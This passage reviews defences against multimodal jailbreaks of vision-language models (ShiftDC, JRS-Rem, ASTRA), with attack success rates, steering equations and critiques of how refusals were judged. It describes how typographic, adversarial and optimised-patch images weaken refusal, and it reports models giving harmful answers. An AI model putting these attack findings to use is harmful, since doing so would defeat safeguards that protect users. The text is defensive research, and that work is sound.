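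ECSO, an earlier defence that replaces the image with a caption, is a fairer comparison. Zou and colleagues skipped its usual first step, in which the model checks whether its own answer is safe, and applied the defence to every input. This made it close to the captioned version that ShiftDC uses as its reference. On the same eight scenarios, ECSO's ASR for typographic images was about 13%, so the caption alone can provide most of ShiftDC's gain in safety.

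Results on FigStep were similar, although the safety direction came from MM-SafetyBench. ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%, and ECSO lowered it to 9.7%. Unlike CMRM's text-only reference, ShiftDC's reference includes a caption that turns the words in the image back into text, so the reference contains the harmful request.

All these ASR figures come from keyword matching, which counted an answer as safe if it contained any of about 50 words or phrases, including "However", "avoid", "responsible" and "important to note". Full instructions with a warning at the end would count as safe, so the true ASR may be higher.

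### Utility and false alarms

ShiftDC's main advantage over captioning is that the model can still use the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 on MM-Vet without a defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with ECSO. For Qwen-VL, the scores were 40.9, 39.7 and 30.3. ShiftDC barely changed any model's score on MME.

To check for false alarms, Zou and colleagues asked four of the models, with and without the correction, whether harmless requests were "harmful, unsafe and unethical". On MME, MM-Vet and a sample of LLaVA's training data, the correction never raised the share of wrong "yes" answers by more than 1.6 percentage points. A model can call a request harmless and still decline it, so this test doesn't directly measure over-refusal. It also had no borderline cases, such as a question about a photograph of a kitchen knife.

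The researchers asked the models the same question about harmful requests with images. With ShiftDC, overall accuracy rose to about the level for text. This is some evidence that the correction restores a representation of harm and doesn't just produce refusals, because, as in the test by Zhao and colleagues, simply pushing a model towards words of refusal would favour "no", which here means that the request is harmless.

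### Why defensive prompts cause over-refusal

Simpler defences, such as the well-known AdaShield, add a prompt telling the model to check the image and the request for harm before it answers. Zou and colleagues measured how AdaShield's prompt changed the activations at each layer and compared this change with the safety direction.

The cosine was negative at most layers for both harmless and harmful requests. The prompt pushes both towards the unsafe side, so it can cause over-refusal, just as a fixed refusal vector can. Unlike ShiftDC, which uses the caption as a reference point for each input, the prompt has no such reference point.

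Such prompts lower benchmark scores more in some tests than in others. In this study, AdaShield lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 27.2 and hardly changed its MME score. When Wei and colleagues tested AdaShield on the same model, the model's ScienceQA score fell from 64.0 to 39.5 and its MME score from 1,755 to 1,292.

### Tests on newer models

ShiftDC has been less reliable on models released since. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own steering method on four models. The table gives results without and with ShiftDC.

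| Model | ASR, MM-SafetyBench | ASR, FigStep | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.1% → 47.7% | 28.6% → 22.8% | 2,390 → 2,332 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.7% → 66.8% | 31.8% → 19.6% | 2,111 → 1,479 |
| InternVL2-8B | 69.6% → 47.1% | 43.0% → 20.6% | 2,177 → 2,172 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 77.9% → 78.0% | 42.8% → 54.2% | 2,082 → 1,902 |

Only InternVL2 shows the original pattern of a large gain in safety with almost no downside. This may be partly because images don't shift every model towards "safe". D'Incà and colleagues found that in a smaller Gemma 3 model, activations for both safe and unsafe images lean towards refusal. ShiftDC removes the shift along the safety direction whichever way it points, so it could make such a model less likely to refuse.

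ShiftDC also failed on some requests in HoliSafe, a safety benchmark, where the text and the image are each harmless but the combination is not. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR on these requests from 56.7% to 86.5%, and its dependence on captions may explain why. A caption that lists the objects in the picture may not convey the danger of combining them with the question, and ShiftDC would then move the activation towards that of a harmless request. On SIUO, a similar benchmark, however, the share of unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 42.5%.

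Xiao and colleagues also read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers to requests with harmless text. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but didn't treat it as a risk. In one case, it identified a firearm in the picture, then gave advice on swapping its parts. The model evidently understood the picture, so if it missed anything, it was the harm in the request. Wei and colleagues argue that models often recognise the harm too and still don't refuse. When they retested ShiftDC on HADES's generated pictures, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR only from 77.3% to 67.2%.

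## JRS-Rem: harm that is recognised but not refused

In the ShiftDC account, an image makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. Wei and colleagues, in a paper released in March 2026 and revised that October, argue that the model recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse. Their defence, JRS-Rem, removes the "jailbreak-related shift", the part of an image's effect that turns a refusal into an answer. Zhao and colleagues had found that some jailbreaks of text models suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and Wei and colleagues' hypothesis extends this finding to images.

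### Keeping the harm in the text

Replacing the word "bomb" with "this product" and a picture of a bomb adds an image but also removes the harmful word from the text. If the model then answers, the image may have weakened refusal, or the model may not have connected "this product" with a bomb. Wei and colleagues object that two earlier studies, ShiftDC and *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024), which both relied on implicitly harmful data, changed the wording and the modality together.

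This criticism is only partly fair to ShiftDC. Zou and colleagues left the user's question unchanged and replaced the image with a caption, so their two versions were closer than the bomb example suggests. But this still moved the harm from the image to the text. Their probes' 65% accuracy on images could mean that the models interpret harmful images poorly, rather than that an image disrupts the recognition of harm wherever the harm appears.

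Wei and colleagues therefore kept the whole harmful request in the text and added an image to it. They used the 750 instructions in HADES and the openly harmful versions of 1,680 questions from MM-SafetyBench, which also supplies the usual innocuous versions. They paired each request separately with a generated picture, a typographic image and a combination of the two, giving 7,290 harmful inputs. For comparison, they used 3,000 harmless examples from LLaVA's training data.

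### Three groups of activations

The researchers divided the inputs into three groups: harmless inputs, harmful inputs the model refused, and harmful inputs it answered. They trained linear probes to tell the groups apart and scored the probes by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The probes clearly separated all three groups in LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

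The harmful requests that the model answered stayed separate from the harmless inputs, which is evidence against the idea that images make harmful requests look harmless to the model. However, the harmless inputs come from a different dataset, and the harmful ones are full of words like "hack", so a probe could separate them by topic or style without detecting any judgement that a request is dangerous. The split between refused and answered requests doesn't have this problem, since both come from the same benchmarks, but it is less surprising because at the last token of the prompt the model is about to begin either an apology or an answer.

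Other work supports the idea that a model can represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. *SafeDepth* (2026) read a danger signal from a model's activations at layer 20. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 already registered as dangerous at that layer but still led to a harmful answer.

### Do warnings show recognition?

Harmful answers often contain warnings, which Wei and colleagues take as further evidence that the model recognised the harm. They counted an answer as containing a warning if it included any phrase from a fixed list, such as "illegal", "unethical", "please note that" or "it is essential to".

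An example in the paper shows a weakness of this method. A model gives instructions for hacking into personal devices and ends with a real warning that hacking is illegal. But one of the steps says "it is essential to cover your tracks to avoid detection". That phrase is on the list, so the answer would have counted as containing a warning even without the real one.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) gives an idea of how often such lists go wrong. Its list for detecting refusals also included ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings. Three researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, and the list matched their majority label on 80% of them. The list marked more replies as refusals than the researchers did.

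In a manual review of harmful answers to multi-image requests, *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) also found replies that raised safety concerns and then gave the harmful procedure, so the pattern isn't an artefact of keywords. But even a genuine warning at the end of an answer shows only that the model links the topic with risk by then, perhaps because it has just written instructions for hacking. The model may not have recognised the harm before it began to reply, which is when the shift occurs. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, has a category called "performative safety" for disclaimers that a model adds after it has already decided to comply.

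Zou and colleagues' keyword matching would have counted the hacking answer as safe because it contains the word "illegal", but Wei and colleagues treat it as a jailbreak in which the model recognised the harm.

Asking the model what it sees is a more direct test. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models that take video. Given a neutral prompt, the models labelled the content of harmful videos with an average accuracy of 91%, and the weakest reached 81%. When a harmful video came with an innocuous but related question, the models gave harmful answers 48.3% of the time and refused only 14.2%. With openly harmful questions, they refused 53.1% of the time. Better understanding didn't make the models safer. InternVL3.5-8B had the highest labelling accuracy, 95.5%, but its ASR was still 49.1%. Poor vision therefore can't explain much of this failure. However, a correct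 label shows only that a model understood the video, not that it recognised the request as harmful.

### Measuring and removing the shift

JRS-Rem uses a direction that runs from the refused harmful requests to the answered ones:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}.$$

Each layer has one such direction. ShiftDC's direction comes from comparing harmless requests with harmful ones, so it mixes harm with refusal. Here both groups are harmful, so the subtraction should cancel what they share, including the harm. The harm may not cancel completely, because the requests a model refuses could be the ones it represents as most harmful.

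The image-induced shift $m$ is the activation with the image minus the activation for the same text without it. JRS-Rem computes how far this shift extends along $d$, and also its cosine similarity with $d$:

$$j = m \cdot d, \qquad c = \frac{j}{\lVert m \rVert}.$$

If $c$ is above 0.2, the method subtracts the component along $d$. Otherwise it leaves the activation alone:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{img}} - j\,d \quad \text{if } c > 0.2.$$

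The correction applies to the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. It takes two extra passes over the prompt but, unlike ShiftDC, needs no caption.

In the two-dimensional example, the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2, so $d$ is $(-1,0)$. The image moved the harmful request from $(3,0)$ to $(1,2)$, a shift of $(-2,2)$. This gives $j = 2$ and $c \approx 0.71$, and the corrected activation is $(3,2)$, the same as with ShiftDC. If a holiday photograph moves a harmless request from $(0,0)$ to $(-0.3,3)$, $c$ is about 0.1 and JRS-Rem does nothing.

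A shift towards refusal gives a negative $c$, so JRS-Rem leaves it alone, whereas ShiftDC would remove it.

Wei and colleagues found that $c$ tends to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. They chose a threshold of 0.2 after comparing ASR on HADES with accuracy on ScienceQA, two of their evaluation benchmarks. The exact value has little effect on safety and matters mainly for harmless inputs. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0 reduced ASR on HADES only from 12.4% to 11.4%, but accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 64.0% to 59.3%.

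The two kinds of shift may be closer in direction than these cosines suggest. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the average shifts from harmless and jailbreak images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine between them was 0.949 at layer 16, and they differed mainly in length. The two findings are compatible, because a cosine of 0.949 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, which is enough for one shift to have a cosine of 0.1 with $d$ and the other 0.4. But the threshold then depends on a fairly small difference in angle and ignores length, which the audit found to be the clearer signal.

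A blank image can weaken refusal, but a relevant picture weakens it more. HADES has five generated pictures for each instruction, and Wei and colleagues ranked them by their CLIP similarity to the text. Closer matches produced larger shifts along $d$ and a higher ASR.

### Does the direction control refusal?

The researchers computed the direction from 50 refused and 50 answered examples from HADES, keeping only examples on which all three of their judging methods agreed. Ten random draws of this size gave directions very similar to the one from the full dataset.

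Other datasets give directions similar to the one from HADES. Wei and colleagues computed nine directions from HADES, MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K (a set of 2,000 harmful prompts), using each of the three image types. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, every pair of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. When they replaced the HADES direction with one from either of the other datasets, ASR changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Directions from a single category of harm, such as violence or privacy, also worked on the other categories.

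To test whether the direction causes the behaviour, they then edited the activations and left the text and images unchanged. Removing half of the shift lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR on HADES from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered ASR to 12.4%. Removing an equal amount along a random direction had almost no effect. Conversely, adding the direction to harmful requests that the model had refused made it answer between 68% and 80% of them, depending on the strength, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

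This is much stronger evidence than the correlation between shifts and successful attacks in the ShiftDC study. It shows that the direction controls refusal, but not that the model recognises the harm. A direction that changed how harmful a request seemed to the model could pass the same tests, since adding a harmfulness direction also makes text models refuse. Zhao and colleagues' test, which asked the model whether a request could cause harm, would help to show whether the direction changes the model's judgement of harm or only its refusal.

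### Attack success and utility

The table gives ASR without and with JRS-Rem on openly harmful text with combined images, which contain both a picture and written words.

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% → 6.1% | 73.1% → 5.7% | 43.6% → 9.6% |
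| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% → 2.8% | 20.6% → 3.7% | 20.5% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% → 2.0% | 17.4% → 4.3% | 13.8% → 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4% → 0.9% | 6.0% → 2.9% | 7.0% → 3.1% |

ASR fell in every case, though the newer Qwen models left much less to correct.

To test implicit harm, the researchers replaced the text with harmless wording and kept the combined images. The same direction, taken from explicit examples, lowered ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 67.2% to 19.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 62.3% to 12.9% for ShareGPT4V. On HADES, it lowered ASR from 66.8% to 9.2% for ShareGPT4V but only from 67.0% to 35.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

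These reductions are harder to explain than the explicit ones. The correction moves the activation along $d$ back to where the text alone would put it, and here the text is harmless. What makes the model refuse must therefore come mostly from the rest of the activation, which still contains information from the image. This fits the hypothesis that the model had recognised the harm and that the shift was blocking refusal. The correction might also push the model towards refusal whenever an image contains alarming words. Asking harmless questions about such images would test this.

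The implicit data also made harm easier to recognise. Wei and colleagues chose combined images because the written words made a model less likely to miss the content. A model that can read the word "bomb" doesn't have to work out the danger from a scene.

The adversarial tests included rotated, mirrored and encoded images, images optimised against LLaVA-1.5-7B, and shuffled instructions. Across three models, ASR ranged from 24.5% to 85.2% without a defence and from 2.6% to 14.9% with JRS-Rem. The tests with transformed images kept the original harmful text, so they provide little evidence about attacks that hide the request entirely in the image.

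To test whether an attacker who knows about the defence could work around it, the researchers simulated one with full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the directions and the threshold. The attacker optimised a patch covering a quarter of the image to make the model comply without triggering the correction. On 100 HADES examples, the best such patch reached an ASR of 14%. A patch made without knowledge of the defence reached 12% with JRS-Rem on and 79% with it off. This is encouraging, but it covers one kind of attack on one model, and a single patch had to work for all 100 requests. An image optimised for just one request might do better.

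JRS-Rem hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its ScienceQA and MME scores didn't change. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.5 points on ScienceQA and about 15 of its 2,030 points on MME. Over-refusal is most likely on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about storing a rifle safely. These benchmarks don't focus on such requests, so they can't rule it out there.

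### Retesting the earlier methods

Wei and colleagues also ran four earlier defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. All ASR figures below are for combined images.

| Defence | HADES, explicit | HADES, implicit | MM-SafetyBench, explicit | MM-SafetyBench, implicit | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 67.0% | 81.4% | 67.2% | 32.1 | 1,755 |
| AdaShield | 29.0% | 35.2% | 35.3% | 45.8% | 27.3 | 1,292 |
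| ECSO | 31.6% | 44.1% | 23.1% | 26.8% | 30.1 | 1,506 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 60.4% | 45.7% | 38.3% | 30.0 | 1,573 |
| CMRM | 74.5% | 52.6% | 48.7% | 30.1% | 15.3 | 680 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 35.3% | 11.7% | 19.1% | 31.6 | 1,755 |

ShiftDC and CMRM did far worse here than in their original papers. ShiftDC lowered ASR on HADES by only 12 percentage points, and CMRM cut the MM-Vet score by more than half.

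The data used to derive ShiftDC's direction may explain part of its result. That data came from MM-SafetyBench, as in the original study, and ShiftDC worked better on that benchmark than on HADES. JRS-Rem had the corresponding advantage on HADES, but it also had the lowest ASR on MM-SafetyBench, so the choice of data can't explain the whole gap between the two methods.

The two groups also judged responses differently. Zou and colleagues used a long keyword list, while Wei and colleagues used a majority vote of three methods: a shorter list of refusal phrases and the safety classifiers Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. If ShiftDC often makes a model add a warning without refusing, it would look effective under the long list and weak under the vote.

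ECSO replaces the image with a caption. In the retest, ECSO and ShiftDC used captions from the same model, yet ECSO's ASR on HADES was 31.6% and ShiftDC's was 72.9%. The captions evidently contained enough information to make the model refuse most requests, but moving the activation along ShiftDC's safety direction didn't have the same effect. This suggests, as Wei and colleagues argue, that a direction separating harmful from harmless requests isn't the one that controls refusal.

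The choice of layers could also explain the failure on LLaVA-1.5-7B. ShiftDC is sensitive to this choice, and the description of the retest doesn't specify a layer range. But ShiftDC lowered ASR on HADES from 71.7% to 26.5% on a similar model, ShareGPT4V, which has the same type of vision encoder and backbone as LLaVA-1.5. The failure on LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore doesn't show that the method fails in general.

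For CMRM, an implementation problem seems likely. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, the per-sample form lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ScienceQA score by only about 2 points, but in the retest the score fell from 64.0 to 45.2. The retest's MME score of 680 is even stranger, because a model could get 700 by always answering "yes". MME has 14 parts and asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". Each part gives up to 100 points for individual answers and up to 100 for getting both questions about an image right, so always answering "yes" earns 50 points per part. With CMRM, the retested model was barely using the images, if it was giving valid answers at all.

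One possible cause is the sign error in CMRM's published formula, if the researchers implemented the formula as written. But the correct version might also damage vision in a way that the original tests missed, and the retest can't distinguish between these explanations.

CMRM has a weak effect on ASR for the more ordinary reason that it subtracts only the effect of a blank image. Pictures that match the harmful request more closely cause larger shifts, and CMRM leaves that extra shift in place. Liu and colleagues tested it with everyday photographs that had little to do with the request, whereas the pictures in HADES illustrate the request.

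### Which inputs each explanation fits

The hypothesis that the model recognises harm but fails to refuse best explains cases where openly harmful text is paired with an image. The backbone can read the request, and even a blank image can lead the model to answer it, so misreading the image can't be the cause. The hypothesis is also plausible for typographic images, provided the model reads the words correctly.

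Perception failure is a better explanation when the model has to infer the danger from a scene, or from a harmless image and a harmless question together. Removing a shift can't make the model detect a danger it missed. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B missed the danger in a minority of its unsafe answers. More often, the model responded to the dangerous part of the image without treating it as a risk, which doesn't fit either explanation well.

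For newer models, implicit harm is the larger problem. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B had an ASR of 6.0% on the explicit version of MM-SafetyBench. Xiao and colleagues measured 43.1% on MM-SafetyBench, where the text is normally innocuous, although they used a different evaluation.

Wei and colleagues tested no model above 19 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the same direction works in much larger ones. JRS-Rem also requires access to a model's activations. Developers can apply it to their own models, and anyone can apply it to open-weight models, but customers who only use a model through a company's API can't. JRS-Rem doesn't protect against jailbreaks written entirely in text, because without an image there is no shift to remove.

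## ASTRA: steering vectors taken from adversarial images

The defence ASTRA uses a direction extracted in advance from adversarial images. It subtracts this direction from an activation only if the activation already points that way. Unlike ShiftDC and JRS-Rem, ASTRA doesn't need to compare each request with an image-free version, so it can also act on text-only jailbreaks.

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) introduced ASTRA in *Steering Away from Harm*, a month after CMRM, and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025. They were also early to report that text-derived directions worked much less well against adversarial images than ASTRA's own.

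### Finding the tokens that cause compliance

ASTRA starts with 16 adversarial images, which are perturbed ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues wanted only the visual tokens that do most to produce compliance. Subtracting the activation for an empty image from the activation for each adversarial image would also capture the photograph's content, such as a lizard, along with the attack.

To find them, they masked a random subset of an image's visual tokens, paired the image with a harmful instruction, and measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure". Let $g_i$ be 1 if token $i$ stays and 0 if it is masked. The measurement is

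$$f(g) = \log P(\text{“Sure, …”} \mid \text{image masked by } g,\ \text{instruction}).$$

After 96 random maskings, they fitted a linear model:

$$f(g) \approx b + \sum_i w_i g_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much token $i$ contributes to compliance. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual tokens, so there are 576 weights to estimate from 96 measurements, and ordinary regression would have no unique answer. The researchers used Lasso, which chooses the weights that minimise

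$$\sum_{n} \Big(f(g_n) - b - \sum_i w_i g_{n,i}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The second term penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This assumes that a few tokens cause most of the attack's effect and that their individual effects add up. If two tokens cause compliance only in combination, the linear model will partly miss their joint effect.

The researchers then masked the 15 tokens with the largest weights and compared the activations with and without them, at the last token of the prompt:

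$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\text{images in } D} \big(x_{\text{full}} - x_{\text{masked}}\big).$$

ASTRA ran the attribution three times per image, with different harmful instructions. If every run used 96 maskings, 16 images took about 4,600 passes through the model. That is much less compute than retraining, though the method also requires making the adversarial images first.

The final subtraction used an empty user message with both versions of the image, so the vector can't contain the harmfulness of any particular request. It contains whatever the selected tokens add, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a direction of harmful response.

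### Steering in one direction only

ASTRA steers at a single layer, the 14th in 7-billion-parameter models and the 20th in 13-billion-parameter ones. It changes the activations of the tokens the model generates, but not those of the prompt.

The simplest rule would subtract the same amount from every activation, with $\hat v$ as the unit vector along $v$:

$$x' = x - \alpha \hat v.$$

On MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL, this worked well against adversarial images but lowered scores on MM-Vet, because it moved harmless activations just as far. Wang and colleagues therefore made the strength depend on the angle between the activation and the vector:

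$$x' = x - \alpha \max\big(\cos(x, v),\, 0\big)\, \hat v.$$

The maximum makes the rule one-sided. An activation that points away from $v$ has a negative cosine, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Without the maximum, the rule would push such an activation towards compliance.

This rule still fails if all activations cluster far from the origin. Suppose $\hat v = (1,0)$ and activations cluster around $(10,10)$. A harmless request is at $(9,11)$ and an adversarial one at $(12,11)$. Their cosines with $\hat v$ are

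$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{9^2 + 11^2}} \approx 0.63, \qquad \frac{12}{\sqrt{12^2 + 11^2}} \approx 0.74.$$

The harmless request would get about 86% as much steering as the adversarial one. Both cosines mostly reflect where the cluster lies. If the cluster were around $(-10,10)$ instead, the same two requests would be at $(-11,11)$ and $(-8,11)$. Both cosines would be negative, so the rule would steer neither request.

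The solution is to measure angles from the centre of the cluster, $x_0$. Subtracting $(10,10)$ turns the two activations into $(-1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, with cosines of about $-0.71$ and $0.89$. Now only the adversarial request gets steered. Wang and colleagues call this re-centring step activation calibration, and the full rule is

$$x' = x - \alpha\, \lVert x \rVert \max\big(\cos(x - x_0, v),\, 0\big)\, \hat v.$$

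The vector $v$ needs no re-centring, because it is a difference between two activations and the centre cancels out.

To estimate $x_0$, the researchers asked each model "What is the image about?" for 21 ImageNet images and averaged the activations of the tokens it generated. This sample is small and covers only one task, so other kinds of harmless requests could lie some way from $x_0$. Within the sample, the components along $v$, measured from $x_0$, average to zero, so unless all of them are exactly zero, some are positive and ASTRA steers those tokens slightly. JRS-Rem uses a threshold to avoid such small corrections.

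The factor $\lVert x \rVert$ also makes the correction larger than a projection. In the example, the adversarial activation lies 2 units beyond the centre along $\hat v$, but with $\alpha = 1$ the rule subtracts $0.89 \times 16.3 \approx 14.6$. This moves the activation from $(12,11)$ to about $(-2.6,11)$, far past the centre.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ between 5 and 15, depending on the model and attack. Cosines in thousands of dimensions are usually much smaller than in this example, but with $\alpha = 7$ and a cosine of only 0.1, the rule still subtracts a vector 70% as long as the activation. The paper describes ASTRA as removing the harmful direction, but the rule can push an activation far in the opposite direction.

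### Results against adversarial images

The researchers tested MiniGPT-4-13B, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B in two ways. In the jailbreak test, they paired 110 harmful requests with adversarial images, and a classifier from HarmBench classified the answers. In the toxicity test, the models continued 100 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for provoking offensive text, and the classifier Detoxify scored the continuations from 0 to 100%.

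The adversarial images came in four strengths, which let each colour value change by at most 16, 32 or 64 out of 255, or by any amount. The figures below are averages over all four. JailGuard is a defence that alters the image several times and checks whether the model's replies diverge. The two text-derived vectors come from examples of refusal and from jailbreak prompts.

| Model and measure | Ordinary image, no defence | Adversarial image, no defence | JailGuard | Refusal vector | Jailbreak-prompt vector | ASTRA |
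|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, ASR | 24.6% | 48.6% | 29.5% | 19.1% | 38.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, ASR | 0.0% | 71.5% | 19.1% | 33.9% | 69.1% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, ASR | 13.6% | 54.3% | 23.2% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| MiniGPT-4, toxicity | 30.7% | 48.8% | 19.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, toxicity | 38.5% | 52.8% | 27.6% | 45.1% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, toxicity | 75.0% | 84.8% | 76.2% | 64.1% | 53.3% | 34.8% |

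ASTRA had the lowest average in every row. The conditions were favourable, though, because each vector came from adversarial images of the same strength as the test images.

In five of the six rows, ASTRA also went below the level for an ordinary image, so it must do more than cancel the perturbation. It may suppress harmful answers in general, or it may make the model less responsive to the request. The sample replies suggest that the model is at least sometimes less responsive. When asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices, LLaVA-1.5 with ASTRA described a lizard on a branch. When asked to write a computer virus, MiniGPT-4 said the image wasn't showing up and requested another. But Qwen2-VL plainly refused when asked how to obtain illegal drugs.

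Wang and colleagues checked the quality of the replies with perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to a language model. On the jailbreak test, perplexity rose from 3.7 to 8.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and by about 2 points for the other two models, which they consider a reasonable range. But fluent text that has nothing to do with the request, such as a description of a lizard, also has low perplexity, so this check doesn't measure whether a reply is relevant.

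### Do vectors from text fail on images?

Wang and colleagues concluded that steering methods for language models don't carry over to VLMs, and that text and image jailbreaks work through different mechanisms. These conclusions are stronger than their results support.

The vector from jailbreak prompts failed on Qwen2-VL, where it barely changed the ASR and raised toxicity, but it more than halved the ASR on LLaVA-1.5. The refusal vector more than halved the ASR on all three models and did better than JailGuard on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. It was much less effective at reducing toxicity, perhaps because a request to complete a sentence gives the model less reason to refuse than a request for illegal instructions.

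The researchers mainly object that the refusal vector makes a model refuse more often whatever the input, a known weakness of fixed-strength steering. If they applied the text-derived vectors at a fixed strength, as this objection implies, the comparison changed both the source of the vector and the steering rule. Testing a text-derived refusal vector with ASTRA's one-sided rule and re-centring would have isolated the effect of the source. The utility tests don't isolate it either, because they compare ASTRA only with undefended models.

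*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which introduced the defence NullSteer, attributes the poor results of text-derived vectors to a "lack of multimodal coupling". Its figures for those vectors match Wang and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so they are unlikely to come from an independent test. D'Incà and colleagues later found that a refusal direction learned from text can work well on images.

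ASTRA's results also cast some doubt on the claim of separate mechanisms. A vector taken entirely from adversarial images was effective against GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a text prompt. To explain this, Wang and colleagues suggest that different attacks eventually lead to a common harmful direction. If so, a good vector taken from text should be able to capture the same direction.

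### Attacks that ASTRA wasn't built for

The GCG test was part of a wider test of transfer, which used only vectors taken from the weakest adversarial images. The researchers used 80 requests from eight MM-SafetyBench scenarios and, for GCG, 55 openly harmful instructions. The table gives ASR without and with ASTRA.

| Model | Generated pictures | Typographic images | Both combined | GCG (text only) |
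|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.75% → 3.75% | 43.75% → 11.25% | 43.25% → 8.75% | 58.18% → 9.09% |
| Qwen2-VL | 20.00% → 11.25% | 38.75% → 33.75% | 61.25% → 40.00% | 81.82% → 30.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.75% → 8.75% | 22.50% → 6.25% | 55.00% → 25.00% | 92.73% → 14.55% |

ASTRA transferred well on two of the models but unevenly on Qwen2-VL, where it prevented a net four harmful answers out of 80 on typographic images.

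The vectors transferred better to new kinds of adversarial image. Without a defence, ASR was between 69% and 90% on sketches, paintings and striped patterns perturbed using three optimisation methods. ASTRA reduced it to at most 1.8% on LLaVA-1.5, 16.4% on MiniGPT-4 and 21.8% on Qwen2-VL.

*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) retested ASTRA as a baseline for its own defence, using 40 harmful requests in eight forms, including FigStep, HADES and several adversarial attacks. With ASTRA, average ASR fell from 62.8% to 9.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 24.4% to 9.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On a 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 with a Llama 2 backbone, it fell only from 25.6% to 22.5%, and ASTRA hardly affected the two attacks that caused most of the harmful answers. On one attack with shuffled text and images, ASTRA raised Qwen2.5-VL's ASR from 17.5% to 32.5%, a difference of only six requests.

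### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues tested what the token selection and the re-centring contribute by removing each from the Qwen2-VL version. They replaced the selected tokens with the difference between the whole adversarial image and an empty one.

Average ASR on the jailbreak test was 71.5% for the undefended model and 61.1% for ASTRA with neither component. Token selection alone lowered it to 49.8%, re-centring alone to 39.9%, and both together to 11.2%. Token selection, which improves the vector, evidently helps much more when re-centring is also used to identify which activations point along it.

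Steering with a random noise vector left ASR at 69.3%. This control is less informative than it looks, because ASTRA sets the steering strength by the cosine between the vector and the activation. In a space of several thousand dimensions, that cosine is typically about 0.02 for a random vector, so the steering was also much weaker. Wei and colleagues ran a fairer control for JRS-Rem by removing equal amounts along the real and random directions.

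Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the vector controls behaviour in another test, on MiniGPT-4. They added or subtracted a fixed amount of the vector, equal to 80% of the activation's length. In suitable middle and late layers, this could make the output more or less harmful.

### Time and ordinary tasks

ASTRA performs one extra vector subtraction per generated token, so it adds almost no time. The table compares each model with and without the defence. The XSTest column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

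| Model | Time per token | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 173.19 → 173.77 ms | 19.40 → 20.62 | 35.90 → 35.82 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.68 → 40.69 ms | 32.62 → 30.55 | 72.94 → 73.23 | 98.0% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27.43 → 27.98 ms | 49.13 → 48.66 | 78.00 → 78.69 | 73.6% → 74.0% |

JailGuard, which generates nine replies, took 1,558 milliseconds per token on MiniGPT-4, and ECSO took 458.

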